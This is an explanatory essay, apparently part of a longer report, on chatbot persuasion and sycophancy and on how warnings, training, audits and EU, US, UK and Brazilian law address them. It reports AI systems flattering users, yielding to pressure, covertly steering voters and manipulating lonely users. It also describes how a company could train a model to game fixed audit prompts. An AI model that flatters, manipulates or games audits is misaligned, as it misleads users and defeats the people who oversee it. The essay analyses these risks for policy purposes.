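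A short warning can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a paragraph explaining that language models can have motives other than accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then talked to a chatbot that had been instructed to change their minds, about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other.

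Across the two experiments, with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (uncertainty range 37% to 60%). This was a reduction of only about 2 points out of 100 on housing and 3 on the other questions. Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection. Trust in AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could easily be chance.

Participants read the warning just before a conversation in which it was true. If a company put the same warning above every chat, most of the people who saw it would be getting honest answers. They might stop reading it or start to doubt good advice, but the experiments tested neither possibility.

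Making people suspicious of chatbots risks making them doubt good advice. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, ChatGPT was instructed to truthfully correct a belief that most academic economists consider a misconception. The strongest message described ChatGPT's training data as skewed against the participant's party and showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side. It reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who gave up the misconception entirely was 34% without a message and 22% with this one. People who saw it also wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

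Orchinik and Rand's warning worked, but a milder notice that was just as general had no detectable effect. The notice called chatbots helpful but imperfect and possibly biased. The warning may have worked because it mentioned motives and manipulation, while the notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to fix.

Warnings seem to do less against flattery. When a chatbot agreed with people, the warning banner made little difference to how sure they were that they were in the right. This may be because people have less reason to resist agreement than an argument against their own view. If so, a warning would help a voter facing hostile arguments more than a woman who has half decided to leave her partner and is using a chatbot that agrees with her.

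*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer lesson, in which people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model going through its training. Afterwards they knew more about AI and were less susceptible to persuasive chatbots in several realistic scenarios. But neither their self-reported knowledge nor their trust in AI explained the drop in susceptibility, so it is unclear which part of the exercise worked.

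### Training a chatbot to agree less

Developers have known how to reduce some kinds of sycophancy for years. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes models that agreed with plainly wrong sums when the user endorsed them, even though they could identify the sums as wrong. Further training on artificial examples made the models less likely to repeat the user's answer. The training worked best when the researchers first removed examples with claims that the model could not identify as true or false.

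A chatbot should hold its position when a user merely insists, but change it when the user supplies evidence. Ordinary ratings mix these two behaviours together, and a newer method tries to separate them. If the woman writes "I just know he's cheating" for the third time, she has given the chatbot no new reason to agree, but learning that his father is in hospital would be a good reason for it to revise its advice.

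In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the training reward into five parts: resistance to pressure, use of the supplied context, consistency, not agreeing by default, and factual correctness. The method reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on a test using a form of pressure not included in training.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give way may become worse at changing its answer when it should. A test that only counts how often a chatbot gives in would reward this failure. When a user asks about a quarrel, the chatbot at first hears only one side, so failing to change its answer as it learns more could do as much damage as flattery.

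Users may not appreciate the improvement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to make different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often three of these versions agreed with a user's stated view, and how often they answered factual questions correctly while a simulated user argued for a wrong answer.

| Version | Agreed with the user's view | Correct under pressure |
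|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Nearly 400 people then used one of these versions, or a fourth that was mildly flattering, to discuss policy in one study or get feedback on emails in the other. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They rated the flattering versions no better than the ordinary one, but each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a small difference.

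These results give companies little reason to add flattery, but some reason not to remove what is already there. The accurate version didn't visibly benefit users in these tasks either. Their final emails were no better, and they changed their opinions about as often, though they were more likely to lose some confidence in those opinions. However, a complaint about noisy neighbours is a weak test, because flattering the writer does little harm. Tact might also recover some of the lost approval, as in the experiment where people preferred tactful versions of critical comments.

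### Published rules and tests before release

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave. Outsiders can use these to recognise failures, but publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

Tests before release can catch such failures. Google DeepMind included results from its manipulation experiments in the documents it published with Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should count manipulative cues as well as changes in belief, because they can observe these cues in a model's replies before release, while most harm appears later.

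Their test has large gaps when applied to personal advice. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so participants risked little more than a small bonus. Participants also talked to the chatbot only once. And a model could score well on average while still manipulating a few vulnerable users.

Simulated users would let developers test more conversations, including dangerous ones. But *Train Yourself as an LLM* suggests that such tests may overestimate how easily real people give in to a chatbot in a scenario where it tries to get them to hand over money.

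### Audits and access to data

Outsiders can put the same prompts to a chatbot again and again and see whether its answers change after an update. They need many repetitions, because the answers vary by chance. Suppose a chatbot recommends a party to a certain kind of voter 30% of the time. In ten runs, an auditor could easily see the party once or five times. The uncertainty, as a rough 95% range, is:

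1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / number of runs)

The margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way with ten runs, and 6 points with 200. An auditor comparing the chatbot before and after an update, with 200 runs each time, would need to see a shift of about 9 points to rule out chance. Small audits like the Hungarian one can therefore show that advice is unstable, but they can't measure a modest lean towards one party.

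A company that knows an audit's fixed prompts can train its model to do well on them. Repeating the prompts more times doesn't solve this, so auditors should keep some secret and replace them regularly. They should also test the public version of the product, with memory both on and off.

Researchers need usage data to learn how many people receive bad answers, which even a perfect audit would not show. The companies hold this data and mostly publish it as totals they choose. Independent access would let researchers check how many voters ask for a recommendation, or follow consenting users over time to see whether long conversations come before a delusion or after it. Because the chats are extremely private, a company could let approved researchers run their analyses on its own computers and take away only totals.

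Auditing chatbots also requires funding. Erikson suggests that governments or companies fund universities and civil-society groups to do it, or that governments require companies to hire independent auditors. The EU already requires independent audits of large platforms under its Digital Services Act. California's legislature passed a bill requiring audits of AI models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

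### When EU law prohibits manipulation

The European Union's AI Act contains a direct ban on manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides the ban into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

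1. A company or other organisation puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

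The Commission reads "purposefully" more broadly than the word suggests. A system can meet the second condition if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human ratings, even if its maker did not intend the manipulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* agrees that the ban applies without intent. A company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

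The table applies the conditions to two invented cases. In one, a chatbot assures the woman that she was right to read her boyfriend's messages. In the other, an operator secretly instructs a chatbot to make one candidate look better in every answer about an election.

| Condition | Flattery after a quarrel | Covert steering of voters |
|---|---|---|
| System on the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
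| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Possibly, if training rewarded flattery and the company did little about it | Very probably, because the operator hides its aim and misleads voters by selection |
| Distorted decision | Possibly, if she would otherwise have apologised | Yes, for voters who would have chosen someone else |
| Significant harm | Probably not | Doubtful |

Flattery would usually not meet the last condition, that the harm be significant. The European Commission tells regulators to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A week of hurt silence would not be enough, and a break-up might not be a harm at all. But if a chatbot flattered a man in a manic episode into stopping his medication, the harm could easily be significant. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that leads users into dangerous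 exercise. The ban would cover that chatbot even if the company never intended this result, provided the company had failed to take precautions.

Steering voters is the clearer case of manipulation, but the ban may not cover it. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main kinds, and treats harm to society as a possible addition to them. Voting for a candidate they would not otherwise have chosen does not in itself make people ill or poorer. A regulator could argue that the number of people affected makes the harm significant, or that a distorted election harms voters as a group, but the guidelines do not settle this.

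An operator that used the same secrecy to make lonely people dependent would face more legal risk. The Commission gives the example of a companion app whose emotional cues encourage behaviour resembling addiction and may lead to suicide. De Freitas and colleagues think the clinging farewells they found match both the EU's language on manipulation and the US Federal Trade Commission's description of "dark patterns", designs that impair people's autonomy. They may well be right about the techniques, but an extra minute of chat would not be significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of how such farewells affect users over months.

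*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) criticises the ban for covering only intentional manipulation and missing replies that are accurate but misleading. The Commission's interpretation answers much of this, because it does not require intent and draws on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can count as misleading because of how a company presents it. The paper's objection that the ban sets too high a threshold for harm is stronger. Google DeepMind's researchers measured smaller harms than the Act covers, partly because small harms to individuals may add up across a society.

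Honest encouragement remains legal. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of chatbots for patients, concludes that a health chatbot may nudge people if it does so openly and respects their autonomy. For example, it could remind someone to take a prescribed medicine, but it should not exploit their fear of illness.

The EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act kept the ban on manipulation and, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), added two prohibited practices from 2 December 2026. It postponed the stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include chatbots that count as medical devices of medium or higher risk. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system was not delayed, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus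 on Artificial Intelligence* explains. That duty helps against impersonation, but most people who ask ChatGPT about a partner already know it is an AI.

### American and British rules

US states have regulated particular products instead of manipulation in general. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI as therapy and barred licensed therapists from leaving treatment decisions to it, though they may use it for administration. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements, adds protections for children and lets injured users sue.

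These laws address some of the most serious risks, but none sets a standard for ordinary advice about how to handle a quarrel or how to vote. The Illinois law also depends on what counts as therapy. For example, a general chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise to someone with a tight chest does something a therapist might do, but it doesn't claim to be a therapist.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can investigate a wider range of conduct. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. In 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. An inquiry does not prove wrongdoing, but it allows the FTC to obtain internal company records that outside auditors cannot.

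The UK's Online Safety Act was written for search engines and services where users share content, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time can fall outside it. The government has announced plans to bring chatbots under the Act. This would help most with illegal content, such as messages that encourage suicide, and less with flattery and poor voting advice, which are legal and would probably remain so.

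### Whether to regulate voting advice

The case for regulating chatbots' voting advice is that many people may soon rely on it and cannot check how the chatbot reached its answer. Erikson reports that before the UK's local elections in May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so. Users would also struggle to detect a sponsor's influence, or pressure from the US government on an American company during a foreign election.

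Brazil has taken the strictest approach. In March 2026 its electoral court banned chatbots from giving any voting advice. Simon would allow personalised advice only from companies that meet high standards of accuracy, consistency and openness, and would have other chatbots send voters to official sites and voting advice applications. She also sees a gap in EU law, because a chatbot that searches the web and writes its own answer is not quite a search engine or a platform.

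Erikson objects to a ban mainly because it would take away something useful, especially for people with little interest in politics, who stood to gain most in the German test of Gemini. A ban may also be hard to enforce, as suggested by the fact that Claude refused the voter in Los Angeles only briefly.

The free-speech objection is that a government should not decide what people may ask or read about candidates, especially when its own members are running. An official test of "accurate" advice could be used to punish chatbots that criticise the ruling party. In the United States, a ban like Brazil's would face a First Amendment challenge. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech, and the judge in the Florida case over Character.AI declined to treat them as protected at that early stage. But voters also have an interest in receiving information, whatever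 the legal status of the software that writes it.

Audits and disclosure of sponsors raise fewer of these problems than a ban, because voters can still get answers from chatbots. But auditors would have to decide which party correctly matches a voter, and that depends on the formula used to compare them. To avoid certifying a single right answer, they could publish how often each chatbot recommends each party, alongside the results of several publicly documented formulas.
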